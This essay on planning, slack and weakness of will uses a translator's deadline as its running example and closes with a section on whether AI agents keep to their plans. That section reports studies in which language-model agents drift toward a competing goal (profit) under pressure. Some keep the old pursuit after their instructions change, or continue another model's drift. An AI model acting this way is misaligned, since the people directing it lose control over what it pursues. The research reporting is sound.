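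An agent that foresees its own bias can do much better. With delays of 2.5 hours, a Bob who foresaw his bias would know on Monday that he would put the reviews off again on Tuesday, so waiting would mean writing them on Wednesday. That has a perceived cost of 6.75, so he would start at once. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) proved that such an agent never incurs more than 1/β times the lowest possible cost, which here means twice as much. For an agent like Bob, which expects to be unbiased in future, that multiple can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. But when the aim is to collect rewards instead of avoiding costs, Bob has the advantage. He would always get at least half of the best possible total, while an agent that foresaw its bias might get only a tiny fraction of it.

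In the model, the agent's fault is giving too much weight to the present at every step. This assumes that Bob's hours matter equally whichever day he spends them. If he had a good reason to keep Monday free, spending some of the extra hours later would be rational. But in the example, he has no such reason to keep Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday free too.

The rule about rejected options can't help Bob because it requires a stable ranking, and his changes every day. Even a mediocre plan could help him. On Monday he decided to write the reviews on Tuesday. This was worse than starting at once, but if he had kept to it, he would have spent 8.5 hours instead of 16.

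## When does changing or dropping a plan make an act reasonable?

Bob would have saved hours by keeping to Monday's plan. But an agent can also do better by changing a plan, and an act that would have broken the old plan may fit the new one. The translator's week off is an example. By the end of week 4 her schedule has no slack, because she can't do more than 15 pages a week. If she rests in week 5 and changes nothing else, she will miss her deadline.

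### Making room for the week off

She can adjust the plan, keeping all its parts but changing the pace or the date, or she can remove a part.

| What she does | Pages left | Working weeks left | Pages needed per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works through week 5 | 240 | 16 | 15 |
| Rests, and speeds up afterwards | 240 | 15 | 16 |
| Rests, and delivers in week 21 | 240 | 16 | 15 |
| Rests, and drops the afterword | 225 | 15 | 15 |

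Speeding up doesn't work if she really can't write more than 15 pages a week, because she would only be replacing one impossible plan with another. If she calls 15 her limit because her prose gets worse beyond it, she could write 16, but making up for one week off would mean slightly worse prose for the next 15 weeks. Moving the deadline a week later would fully make up for the week off, as long as the publisher agrees.

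Removing the afterword does too. The novel is 285 pages, which take 19 weeks at 15 pages a week, and she has that many weeks if we count the four she has already worked and the 15 after her break. Shortening the afterword would not be enough, because even a five-page afterword would leave her 230 pages to do in 15 weeks, or just over 15.3 a week.

Whether the week off fits her own evaluation then depends on what she gives up. She cares about finding readers for neglected writers. If nobody who reads her language has heard of this novelist, the afterword may do a lot to win him readers, and she would give up something she values for a rest. If the publisher only wanted it to fill out the book, she loses almost nothing. She also gives up little by taking an extra week if she has no plans after week 20, but more if another job starts in week 21.

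She also has to make the change, not just be able to make it, because her plans conflict with her beliefs until she does. If she cuts the afterword in week 19 because she has run out of time, she rescues the book, but that doesn't show that it was reasonable to rest in week 5 with no idea how she would catch up.

### Comparing whole plans

The same week off can therefore be sensible as part of one plan and foolish as part of another. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that this is true of actions in general, so an agent should evaluate plans rather than single acts. In his example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. Both would fit in one load, but the weight might damage the springs. If the agent compares single trips, carrying both may come out best, because no other single trip delivers both metals. Two trips would be better if there is time,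 but taking the gold alone makes sense only because the agent plans to come back for the silver.

Pollock thinks there is usually no plan with the highest expected value for an agent to look for. Suppose a robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is easier to reach. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery may be worth more than just delivering to the first. But delivering to the first and then recharging is better still, and the robot could keep adding useful errands to either plan without end. A plan that covered every possible situation would leave nothing to add, but an agent that tracked only 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰.

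Pollock's solution is to judge a change by its effect on the agent's *master plan*, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. If M is the master plan, C is a change, and MΔC is the master plan after the change, the value of the change is

MEV(C, M) = EV(MΔC) − EV(M)

where EV is expected value. It is rational to make the change if and only if this is positive. A change can add some plans and delete others at the same time. A robot truck that finds a cheaper petrol station should adopt a plan to go there and drop its old plan to refuel, or it will stop at both.

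Suppose the translator values a week's rest at 6 units. She would lose 20 units by missing the deadline without warning, 8 by moving it (because she would start her next job late), and 4 by dropping the afterword. Resting without changing anything else has a net value of 6 − 20 = −14, resting and moving the deadline 6 − 8 = −2, and resting and dropping the afterword 6 − 4 = 2. Only the last option improves her master plan. If she valued the afterword at 7 units, none of the three would.

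This is a good way to set out her choice, but the result depends on her figures. On Monday morning, a week's rest may seem worth 12. Moving the deadline then seems to gain her 4 units, and dropping even an afterword worth 7 seems justified. With Pollock's principle she compares the right things, but she can't use it to check whether tiredness has distorted the comparison.

### Two accounts of weakness of will

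People may call someone weak-willed if she changes a plan because she is tired, but philosophers disagree about what weakness of will is. On the traditional account, it is akrasia, or acting against one's own present judgement of what is best.

This fits the translator if she stays in bed on Monday while thinking that she ought to work. But suppose she first persuades herself that nobody reads afterwords. Then she is acting on her own judgement, so she isn't akratic on the traditional account, however flimsy her reasons are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* recounts Alison McIntyre's objection that treating akrasia as always irrational gives people an incentive to rationalize, since they can escape the charge by adjusting their judgement to suit what they want. McIntyre thinks it is usually better to give in while seeing clearly that one shouldn't than to rationalize.

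Holton holds that a person shows weakness of will when she gives up a resolution too readily, under pressure from the inclinations she made it to resist. Someone who meant to run five miles but breaks a leg isn't weak-willed. A smoker who thinks he ought to quit but has never resolved to is akratic, because he acts against his own judgment, but he isn't weak-willed either. The translator who talks herself into dropping her schedule is weak-willed on this account only if she resolved in advance to keep going when she got tired. If she set the schedule just by dividing 300 pages by 20 weeks, dropping it for no good reason might be capricious, but it wouldn't be weak-willed.

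Because Holton's definition includes the words "too readily", we can't tell whether the translator is weak-willed without already knowing whether she should have kept to her plan. Holton accepts this and thinks that no purely descriptive account will do. Stroud and Svirsky (2025), in *Notes to Weakness of Will*, record that Dodd questioned this part of the account in 2009. The need for a prior judgment is a disadvantage for anyone hoping to use weakness of will as a test of whether dropping a plan was reasonable. If the translator and her publisher disagree about whether dropping the afterword was reasonable, they will also disagree about whether she was weak-willed, and Holton's definition won't settle either dispute.

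Yet it is hard to do without the evaluation. In one of Holton's examples, someone resolves to go without water for two days to see what it feels like. He gives up because he is thirsty, which is the inclination he meant to resist, but continuing regardless of the consequences would be much worse. McIntyre suggests that he failed in one respect, because his attempt to manage himself didn't work, but was not irrational overall. This seems right, and it means that someone can be weak-willed in a thin sense and still make a reasonable choice.

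### What people call weak-willed

Holton originally claimed that his account captured what ordinary people mean by "weakness of will". The philosopher Alfred Mele tested this with a story about Joe, who thinks it would be best to quit smoking but never decides to. Of the students Mele asked, 80% agreed that Joe "displays some weakness of will", which counts against Holton's claim because Joe breaks no resolution. But when Mele asked about the statement that Joe does *not* display any weakness of will, only 58% disagreed.

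May and Holton (2010), in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, suspected a flaw in the story. Joe says that he will have to "psych himself up" to make the decision, so readers may think that he has resolved to decide and then failed. They wrote new stories that separated the two faults. In their first experiment, 97 people each read about one of four characters, including a dieter who eats doughnuts and a Victorian wife who carries out her plan to have an affair although she thinks it wrong. In the second, 274 students read about Carl, who wants to go skydiving but thinks, on his doctor's advice, that he had better not. The versions varied whether he resolved to jump and whether he did. Participants rated how far they agreed that the character displayed weakness of will, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral:

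| What the character acted against | First experiment | Skydiving |
|---|---|---|
| Both judgement and resolution | 5.57 | 4.01 |
| Judgement only | 4.29 | 3.00 |
| Resolution only | 4.19 | 3.54 |
| Neither | 3.08 | 2.00 |

Each fault raised the ratings, but neither alone was enough to make people agree on average. In the skydiving stories, breaking a resolution raised the average by about 1.3 points and acting against judgement raised it by about 0.7, but the two had similar effects in the first experiment. May and Holton conclude that weakness of will is a cluster concept, with clear cases that combine several features and doubtful ones that have only some of them. Holton thus gave up his earlier claim about ordinary usage.

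The skydiving ratings were surprisingly low even when Carl acted against both his judgement and his resolution. May and Holton thought this might be because skydiving is morally neutral, so they ran a third experiment with 117 students. In it, Phil resolves to stay at home and read, but gives in when his friends call. The students rated him as more weak-willed if the friends planned to get drunk and pick fights with immigrant children than if they planned to have pizza and watch a film. Whether he had meant to read French classics or Nazi texts made no significant difference.

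People who call the translator weak-willed may therefore disapprove of what she did as well as be describing how she came to do it. The surveys also leave out the case that matters most for her, since their characters' views about what would be best stay the same, whereas she may change her mind about the afterword just when doing so would get her a week off.

Acting against one's judgement may sometimes fit one's values better than following it. In an example from Nomy Arpaly that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Emily has always thought she should finish her doctorate in chemistry, and she dismisses her growing restlessness and sadness whenever she reviews the question. But she isn't suited to chemistry, and if she quit on impulse, she would be doing what most of her beliefs and desires support. Defenders of the traditional account reply that she would still be reasoning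 badly, since she would be ignoring her own conclusion that she should finish.

Both sides can be right, because one assesses what Emily does and the other assesses how she comes to do it. Strength of will doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Yao (2017), in *Strong-willed Akrasia*, points out that a person can be strong-willed in acting against their best judgement. The translator might conclude that she is ill and ought to rest, then force herself to work anyway.

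### Telling a repair from an excuse

Neither account supplies a simple test for whether the translator is repairing her plan or making an excuse, but the arguments so far suggest four questions she can ask. Does she have a new reason for the change? Did she make it before she was tempted? Did she consider how it would harm her other plans? Would she accept it as a policy?

The translator's tiredness is not a new ground for changing the plan if she expected to be tired by week 5 and planned to work anyway. If the publisher calls to say that the book is too long, she has a new ground. But novelty is an imperfect guide. The man who gave up water expected to get thirsty, and Emily had felt restless for a long time, yet both had good grounds for stopping. A new fact can also be a pretext. *Reconsidering Resolutions* points out that temptation often draws attention to real reasons while making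 them look stronger than they are. Someone whose alarm goes off at 7 a.m. for the gym has some reason to stay in bed. So even if the translator called the publisher only because she was looking for a way out, what she learned may justify the change. She should ask whether that reason would still seem sufficient if she weren't tired.

The timing of the change gives her some evidence about this. If she decided to drop the afterword in week 2, when she was well rested and wasn't thinking about a holiday, her tiredness in week 5 can't explain the decision. She won't always have that evidence, because the publisher may not call until week 5. But she can still ask whether she would drop the afterword if she had to take the week it frees at the end, in week 20, instead of now. Suppose she values the afterword at 7 and a free week in week 20 at 6. She would keep the afterword if the free week came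 in week 20, but she would drop it on Monday, when an immediate free week looks worth 12. Unless she needs rest more now than she will in week 20, she is making the same mistake as Bob, who gave too much weight to whatever was immediate.

An excuse also tends to leave out consequences. Dropping the afterword balances the page count, but it puts every remaining chapter back by a week. If the native speaker has set aside a few days in week 12 to check a particular chapter, it may not be ready. Pollock warns that an agent that looks only at the value of a new plan won't notice when that plan makes an old one unworkable. He doesn't expect the agent to trace every consequence. It can assume that its plans don't interfere with each other unless it finds a reason to think they do. The translator can assume the same, provided she looks for such reasons as carefully as she looked for reasons to rest.

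The last question is whether she would accept the change as a policy. Removing the afterword makes up for only one week, because it leaves her with 225 pages and exactly 15 weeks to do them. If she gets tired again and reasons the same way, she will have to cut 15 pages from the novel itself. Five more weeks like that would remove 75 pages, over a quarter of the book. She can't accept a policy of cutting 15 pages whenever she is tired, but she might accept one of dropping an optional part once per book if she is exhausted.

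This test is easy to cheat. She could adopt a policy of resting in the fifth week of any contract that includes a 15-page afterword, which would permit this week off and almost nothing else. A fair policy should mention only what she would think relevant in other cases. Even then, failing the test doesn't prove that this one week off is a mistake. As Tenenbaum's example of drinks at a party showed, accepting every offer can be disastrous even if accepting one isn't wrong. But the policy question can reveal whether she has any limit in mind.

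These questions don't help with excuses that leave the plan unchanged. Schwenkler describes deciding to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He answers some emails, gets coffee, reads a chapter of a new book, consults a colleague and reformats his bibliography. He excuses each as "only" a short break or "just" a way to clear his head. By the time he has to leave, he has added a paragraph and a footnote, without ever deciding not to write. The translator could likewise spend week 5 rereading old chapters and looking up dialect words, and finish only four new pages. She would have no change of plan to examine, so her best protection is to count pages.

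### Changes that leave no time to think

The agent also needs time to ask the four questions. Bratman set aside cases in which someone drops an intention without reconsidering it, such as abandoning a plan to play bridge because of an earthquake. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that such cases are too common for a theory of planning to ignore, especially where conditions change quickly, as in travel, business and politics.

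He proposes an additional norm for plans, *plasticity*: an agent should be ready to modify a plan as circumstances change. This requires leaving some means open on purpose and knowing what could replace them. In his example, someone plans a holiday in Japan as part of a larger plan to see Asia. When a tsunami floods the area, the traveller keeps the larger plan by dropping Japan and planning a visit to Singapore instead.

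Something similar would happen if a pipe burst in the translator's flat on Monday morning. She would stop work and move her books without estimating how the lost days would affect the native speaker's schedule, but nobody would say she was making an excuse, because her reason for stopping is new and obvious and she still means to finish the novel.

Makowski's examples support being ready to change plans better than they support abandoning them without reconsideration. The traveller might drop Japan without a thought, but choosing Singapore takes some deliberation. In another example, a businessman, Mark, prepares for a merger and considers no alternative. The other company withdraws, and Mark's company suffers huge losses. Mark lacked a substitute, which he needed to think about before anything went wrong. He didn't keep his plan too long, since the other company ended it for him.

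### Replacing the standards themselves

The traveller who gives up Japan still wants to see Asia, and the translator who drops her afterword still judges the change by what she has long cared about. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, objects that people sometimes need to replace the standards they have been using to judge their plans. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies are to trust his old doctoral supervisor's advice, ignore outlandish rumours, and keep politics out of his career decisions. The professor loses his post and hears terrible rumours, and his supervisor tells him that things are bound to get better. All his policies support staying, but he should drop them and flee.

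If the professor asked whether he could accept leaving as a policy, he would get the wrong answer. Millgram directs the example at Bratman, who holds that agents govern themselves largely through policies about what to count as a reason. Bratman allows agents to revise these policies, and they could replace each one in light of others, but that doesn't help when the remaining policies support the same mistake. On Bratman's model, it is hard to explain how dropping them all could be the professor's own decision, even though it looks like a clear case of thinking for himself.

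One might reply that he only needed a better policy, such as leaving when the government threatens his life. Millgram answers that even if each situation has some policy that would handle it, a single policy may not handle them all. Nobody can think carefully in advance about circumstances they can't anticipate, so a policy that covered everything would be thoughtless. He adds that researchers in the 1980s tried to build intelligent machines from rules that responded to specific conditions, and gave up.

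Millgram thinks human lives often come in segments. Someone may be a philosopher for some years, then a journalist, then a media consultant, and each occupation has its own standards of success. Plans and policies work well within a segment, where conditions are fairly stable, but they can't guide the move to the next. To make that move, people rely on signals such as boredom, frustration and new interest, which let them sense how things are going before they can explain why. Millgram admits he doesn't yet have a full account of how such signals can guide someone well.

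This objection limits both the four questions and the idea that an act is reasonable if it fits the agent's own evaluation, because the professor's evaluation was part of what had gone wrong. But the signals Millgram relies on also make excuses convincing. Boredom on one Monday in week 5 is little evidence that the translator should do something else, but she has much better evidence if she has been bored throughout her last three books and feels better whenever she teaches.

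She would then have grounds to leave translation, a much larger change than taking a week off. If she decided on Monday that deadlines no longer mattered to her, but a week later went back to translating 15 pages a week for the same publisher, it would be hard to believe that her standards had changed.

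## How much slack should a plan have?

If the translator had agreed to deliver in 26 weeks instead of 20, she could have rested in week 5 without having to work out whether she was repairing her plan or making an excuse. *Slack* is room in a plan that lets it absorb a departure without failing. Because the agent leaves this room in advance, she can use it without revising the plan. The translator's week off would have been one way of carrying out the plan she already had.

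Slack in *time* is the difference between how long the work takes and how long the plan allows for it. If a plan allows 26 weeks for 20 weeks of work, the agent can rest for a week and still deliver on time, so resting passes the filter of admissibility.

Slack in *resources* is money, materials or effort set aside beyond what the agent expects to need. Suppose the translator sets aside $600 of her advance for checking the dialect words but expects to spend $400. If a chapter needs an extra session with the native speaker, she can pay for it without taking money from anything else.

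Slack in *content* is leeway in what counts as success. If her contract had made the afterword optional, she could have left it out and still delivered what she promised. The book would be the same as if she had cut the afterword in week 5, but she would have decided how much the afterword mattered before she was tired.

### The chance of finishing on time

Suppose the translator needs 20 full working weeks, and that each week there is a 20% chance that illness, a family crisis or something else will stop her from working at all. If her deadline is n weeks away, she can lose up to n − 20 of them. Her chance of finishing on time is therefore the sum of the chances of losing no weeks, one week, and so on up to that limit:

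P(on time) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to n − 20

Here k is the number of weeks she loses, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k weeks out of n. With a 20-week deadline she must work every week, and the chance of that is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01. With 23 weeks she can lose up to three, and the chance of losing no more than three is 0.006 + 0.034 + 0.093 + 0.163, or about 0.30.

| Deadline | Weeks she can lose | Chance of finishing on time |
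|---|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 0 | 1% |
| 23 weeks | 3 | 30% |
| 26 weeks | 6 | 75% |
| 28 weeks | 8 | 91% |

She will need 25 weeks on average, but she has only a 62% chance of meeting a 25-week deadline. Slack in content also helps. If the afterword is optional, she needs only 19 working weeks, and her chance of meeting a 23-week deadline rises from 30% to 50%.

Her original 20-week plan was consistent with her beliefs, because she might lose no weeks. Consistency is too weak a standard here. Roy's threshold is more useful. If she considers only plans with at least a 70% chance of success, she will accept a 26-week deadline and reject a 23-week one.

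A week off uses up some of this protection even when the plan allows it. Suppose she has a 26-week deadline and has worked all of the first four weeks. Her chance of finishing on time is 87%, but it falls to 77% if she rests in week 5. The rest may be worth the added risk, but she should consider that risk when deciding whether to take it.

The calculation assumes that she knows her pace, loses whole weeks, and works whenever nothing prevents it. It also assumes that losing one week doesn't make losing the next more likely, which is doubtful for illness. If she instead loses time in two-week blocks, with a 20% chance of losing each block, her chance of meeting a 20-week deadline rises to 11%, because there are fewer occasions for something to go wrong. Her chance stays at 75% with 26 weeks and falls from 97% to 94% with 30 weeks. So when lost weeks cluster, she needs more slack to be nearly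 certain of finishing on time.

### The planning fallacy

People tend to expect their own projects to go as planned even when they know that most similar projects have run late. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the *planning fallacy* in 1979. Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested it in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) by asking 37 students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. Those who finished during the study had predicted 34 days on average but took 55. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met even that date.

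In another study, students named a piece of academic work they intended to finish within a week. Those with an outside deadline expected to take 5.9 days but took 11. Their deadlines were almost 13 days away on average, and the slack between the predicted date and the deadline let 81% of them finish on time.

Buehler and colleagues also had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71% of their thoughts concerned how they would do the task, and only 1% concerned problems they had met in the past. In another experiment, students had to finish a computer exercise that took about an hour. Those given no prompting predicted they would finish in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. Recalling when they had finished similar assignments made little difference. But students who also had to describe how this exercise might go the way those assignments had predicted 7.0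 days on average and took 7.0. Their individual predictions were no more accurate, because some were now too long and others too short. In effect, they had added time for trouble without knowing what the trouble would be, as the translator does by asking for extra weeks.

Later research suggests that people are better at predicting how much work a task involves than when they will finish it. *Backward planning* (Wiese, Buehler and Griffin, 2016) followed 125 people who completed projects of their own choosing. On average, they expected to finish 3.25 days before the deadline and finished 2.15 days before it, but they predicted 17.4 hours of work and did 17.3. *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in 759 operations. Surgeons underestimated the total time in the room by 17%, but not the time they spent operating.

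The bias may be small or absent for short tasks. Brady, Wolters and Yu (2022), in *Self-regulation of time*, asked 210 students to estimate how many minutes a piece of coursework would take in one sitting. About 47% underestimated and 32% overestimated, and the average estimate was two minutes too long. The students had reached the time management unit of a course on how to study, so they may have been unusually careful.

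This suggests that the translator may well be right about her 15 pages a week and wrong about how many weeks she will have for them. She could plan backwards from the deadline. In the study by Wiese and colleagues, people who did so predicted later finishing dates and showed no significant bias, though they did not finish significantly earlier or later than the others. She could also look up how long her last few books took, using her invoices rather than her memory. *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* argues that people may underestimate how long future tasks will take because they misremember how long past ones took.

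### Emergency reserves

Even a sensible amount of slack is little use if the agent uses it up immediately. One way to discourage this is to attach a small drawback to using it. Sharif (2017), in *The Benefits of Emergency Reserves in Goal Preference and Persistence*, describes six studies, conducted with Suzanne Shu, of slack that people may use if they need to but would rather not. The drawback can be purely psychological, such as having to declare an emergency, or it can be that a day off today leaves fewer for later.

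In one study, 226 people could earn a dollar a day for a week by typing out 35 distorted strings of text, of the kind websites use to keep out bots. They also got a $5 bonus for meeting a goal:

| Goal | Share who earned the bonus |
|---|---|
| Five days | 26% |
| Five days, but aim for seven | 34% |
| Seven days, with up to two excused "in case you need it" | 53% |
| Seven days | 21% |

The first three groups could all earn the bonus with five days' work. Describing two of the days as a reserve roughly doubled the success rate compared with a plain five-day goal.

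A spot-the-difference game was used to test whether reluctance to use the reserve mattered. People with an "emergency" point to fall back on found 7.0 differences on average before giving up, compared with 6.3 for people with a "bonus" point that worked the same way. This fits the idea that people try to save an emergency reserve, but the gap was small enough that it could be due to chance.

A reserve may also help after something has gone wrong. Sharif and Shu (2021), in *Nudging persistence after failure through emergency reserves*, recount an earlier experiment in which dieters ate more ice cream if they believed they had just eaten something high in calories. They seem to have seen little point in keeping to a diet they had already broken. An agent that uses an allowed exception has not broken its plan, so it doesn't have this reason to give up.

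Sharif and Shu gave 273 students and staff a daily step target 20% above their usual average and followed them for four weeks. One group had to reach the target five days a week and another seven. Two other groups also had a seven-day goal, but one was allowed two emergency skips a week and the other eight to use at any time during the four weeks. People with weekly skips reached the target on 4.0 days a week and those with monthly skips on 3.8, compared with 3.1 for the five-day goal and 2.8 for the seven-day goal without skips. When people first missed the target early in a week, 60% of those with weekly skips reached it the next day, compared with 42% of those with a five-day goal.

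In an online experiment, researchers gave 1,206 people a series of five word puzzles. To control who failed, they made the second puzzle either easy or very hard to finish in time. People who had to solve all five attempted an average of 2.0 of the remaining three if they had solved the second, but only 1.5 if they had failed it. People with one emergency point in reserve attempted 2.0 whether they had solved or failed the second.

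The translator could use the same idea by treating a 26-week contract as a 20-week plan with six emergency weeks, and writing down each one she uses. This is less certain to work for her, because the same two researchers ran all these experiments, the longest lasted five weeks, and someone else had set the participants' goals. A reserve would at least make her notice that each week off leaves fewer for later.

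### Slack in automated scheduling

A scheduling program has to represent slack explicitly, because it needs to know how late a step can be before it must make a new plan. One common method is the *simple temporal network*, which Rina Dechter, Itay Meiri and Judea Pearl introduced in 1991. The network consists of events and limits on the time between them. Each limit has the form

l ≤ tⱼ − tᵢ ≤ u

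where tᵢ and tⱼ are the times of two events, and l and u are the shortest and longest times allowed between them. Either limit can be absent.

The translator's plan has three main events: she starts (S), finishes the draft of the novel (D), and delivers the book with its afterword (F). The novel takes at least 19 weeks and the afterword at least one. With a 23-week deadline, the limits are:

- D − S ≥ 19
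- F − D ≥ 1
- F − S ≤ 23

If she starts at time 0, the program can combine these limits. She can't deliver before week 20, because she can't finish the draft before week 19 and then needs a week for the afterword. To leave time for that week, she must finish the draft by week 22. So D can fall anywhere from week 19 to week 22, and F anywhere from week 20 to week 23. With a 20-week deadline, each interval shrinks to a single point. With a 19-week deadline, the limits contradict each other, since F would have to be at least 20 and at most 19.

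Both intervals are three weeks wide, but they share the same three weeks of slack. If she finishes the draft in week 22, she has to write the afterword in one week. A program that updates the network after each event will shorten the second interval automatically. A person looking at the original schedule could easily count the slack twice.

The program can keep its plan as long as each event falls within its current interval. But a simple temporal network assumes that the agent can choose when events happen, and the translator can't choose when to be ill. An extension, the *simple temporal network with uncertainty*, distinguishes durations the agent controls from those it doesn't. If the draft could take from 19 to 24 weeks, depending on events outside her control, she might still meet a 23-week deadline, but she would need 25 weeks to be sure. Neither network gives the probability that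 she will meet a shorter deadline, so she still needs a calculation like the one above.

### What slack costs

An agent can use up slack just because it is there. Buehler and colleagues randomly gave students either one week or two to do the one-hour computer exercise. Those with one week finished after 4.3 days on average, and those with two weeks after 9.1 days. The translator's 75% chance of meeting a 26-week deadline assumes she starts at once. If she takes a six-week holiday first, her chance falls back to 1%.

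Slack also delays whatever comes next. Suppose she would lose 20 units by missing the deadline, and she loses 2 units for each extra week she asks for because it postpones her next job. Moving the deadline from 20 weeks to 26 raises her chance of finishing on time by about 73.6 percentage points. She gains 0.736 × 20 = 14.7 units from the better chance and loses 6 × 2 = 12 from the delay, for a net gain of 2.7, the most she can get from any deadline. A 23-week deadline would leave her slightly worse off than no slack, because she would gain 5.7 units and lose 6.

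She would miss this if she considered one week at a time. The first extra week raises her chance by less than 5 points, which is worth only 0.9 units, so she would reject it without considering a longer extension. Sometimes no amount of slack is worth adding. If she lost 3 units for each extra week, she would do better to make the afterword optional or turn the contract down.

Other people's plans depend on hers too. Slack *before* a fixed date makes her assurance more reliable, so if the publisher knows that she works to a firm date in week 26, it can book a printer for week 27 with some confidence. Freedom to move the date makes her assurance less reliable. If she promises the book some time between week 20 and week 30, the publisher can't book a printer until she has nearly finished. If she tells the native speaker that she will need help in one of the weeks from 10 to 16, her flexibility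 reduces his, because he has to keep all seven weeks free or risk being busy when she calls.

Finally, slack in content can leave a purpose so loose that no act counts against it. If the translator's purpose were to translate as much of the novel as felt right, by whatever date suited her, she could take every week off and never depart from it. Her plan would exclude nothing, so it wouldn't help her decide what to do. A purpose can be vague without being this loose, since someone who wants to write a good book can still fail by working too seldom. The translator can check whether her purpose is too loose by asking what would count as failing at it. With six emergency weeks and an optional afterword, she will have failed if the whole novel isn't ready by the end of week 26.

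## Do AI agents keep to their plans over long tasks?

In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated a town in which a language model, a program that continues text, chose each character's actions (*Generative Agents*). When they described a student named Klaus to the model and asked, moment by moment, what he should do next, it had him eat lunch at noon, at half past twelve and again at one. Each lunch made sense by itself, like each of the self-torturer's steps. When the model first wrote a plan for his day, Klaus ate one lunch and then worked on a research paper.

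Later agents no longer have that problem. They write their own plans and can work for hours, and researchers now study how well they keep to those plans. Recent agents usually keep track of their goal. They more often lose track of their progress, miss the moment to act, or write down a sensible rule and then ignore it.

The AI agents discussed here are language models run in a loop. A surrounding program, the *harness*, sends the model its instructions and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the record, and the loop repeats. The text the model reads each time is its *context*. The agent's plan, if it has one, is normally a passage in that context or in a file the agent can open.

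Liu, Dehghan and colleagues point out in *From Plan to Action* (2026) that a language-model agent's plan is only advice. The architecture that Bratman and colleagues designed in 1988 included a filter of admissibility, which rules out options that conflict with existing plans. A typical language-model agent has no such filter, so its plan limits its next action only as far as the model responds to the plan's text.

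A written plan can lose its effect while it is still in the agent's context. A 200-word plan makes up 10% of a 2,000-word context but only 0.2% of a 100,000-word one. When the context gets too long, the harness may also delete old messages or replace them with a summary that omits the plan. Saving the plan in a file preserves it, but this only helps if the agent reads the file and acts on it.

Most of the experiments used models released between 2024 and early 2026. Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact failure rates matter less than what goes wrong and why.

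### When the purpose drifts

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from the objective it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it held. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ever telling it to switch. The researchers measured

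drift = share of money put into goal-aligned stocks without pressure − share under pressure

and counted negative results as zero. An agent that put 80% of its money into low-emission stocks when left alone, but 60% under pressure, would score 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents meant to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to make profits. Drift fell significantly in all four models when the instructions added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

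In a harder version, the agent had instructions to pursue profit temporarily, as a means to its environmental goal, and to switch back once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In 240 runs, some with temporary phases of 64 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch.

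The agents drifted more by failing to sell old stocks than by buying the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost entirely low-emission stocks after the switch, but it kept more of the polluting ones after longer temporary phases. In Bratman's terms, it changed its next steps without completing the revision, because it still held stocks from the old plan.

To look for the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests the models were continuing a pattern in the record, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

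If the explanation is right, an agent that goes on buying polluting stocks when its plan was to stop has lost the intention behind the behaviour. An observer could easily mistake this for stubbornness, as if the agent were holding to a plan too long.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the newer models kept to their goal almost perfectly under 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B generally drifted further. Models that reason at length before answering resisted drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

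A defender of time-slice rationality would say the new model should treat the earlier choices as if a colleague had made them. Here another model had in fact made those choices, and several models followed them despite conflicting instructions that were still in the context.

Some of this drift came from uncertainty about what the goal required. GPT-5-mini drifted when the instructions left it unclear whether the agent had to reinvest existing holdings, but not when they explicitly required it. In the version with a temporary phase, most models that took over from GPT-4o mini identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the old stocks. After a temporary phase of 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten steps.

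Menon and colleagues also tested the opposite case. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they edited its original instructions to ask for low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The researchers count this as a failure, and it is one if the current instructions take precedence. But the record contained no notice of the change, and an agent that valued steadiness would have done the same.

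### When the agent loses its place

An agent can keep its purpose and still lose the arrangement of steps for achieving it. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, gave Llama-3.1-70B household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it somewhere. They compared how often it succeeded when the harness deleted different parts of the record:

| What the agent could still read | Runs completed |
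|---|---|
| Everything | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Its instructions and the last four messages | 33 of 150 (22.0%) |
| The same, plus its plan | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 of 150 (24.7%) |

Deleting old messages cut the success rate by 34.7 percentage points, and keeping the plan recovered none of that, so losing the plan can't be the main reason for the drop. A plan to find an apple and heat it is little use to an agent that no longer knows which cupboards it has searched or which steps remain. Only the totals survive from the data, so the small differences between the last three rows may be chance.

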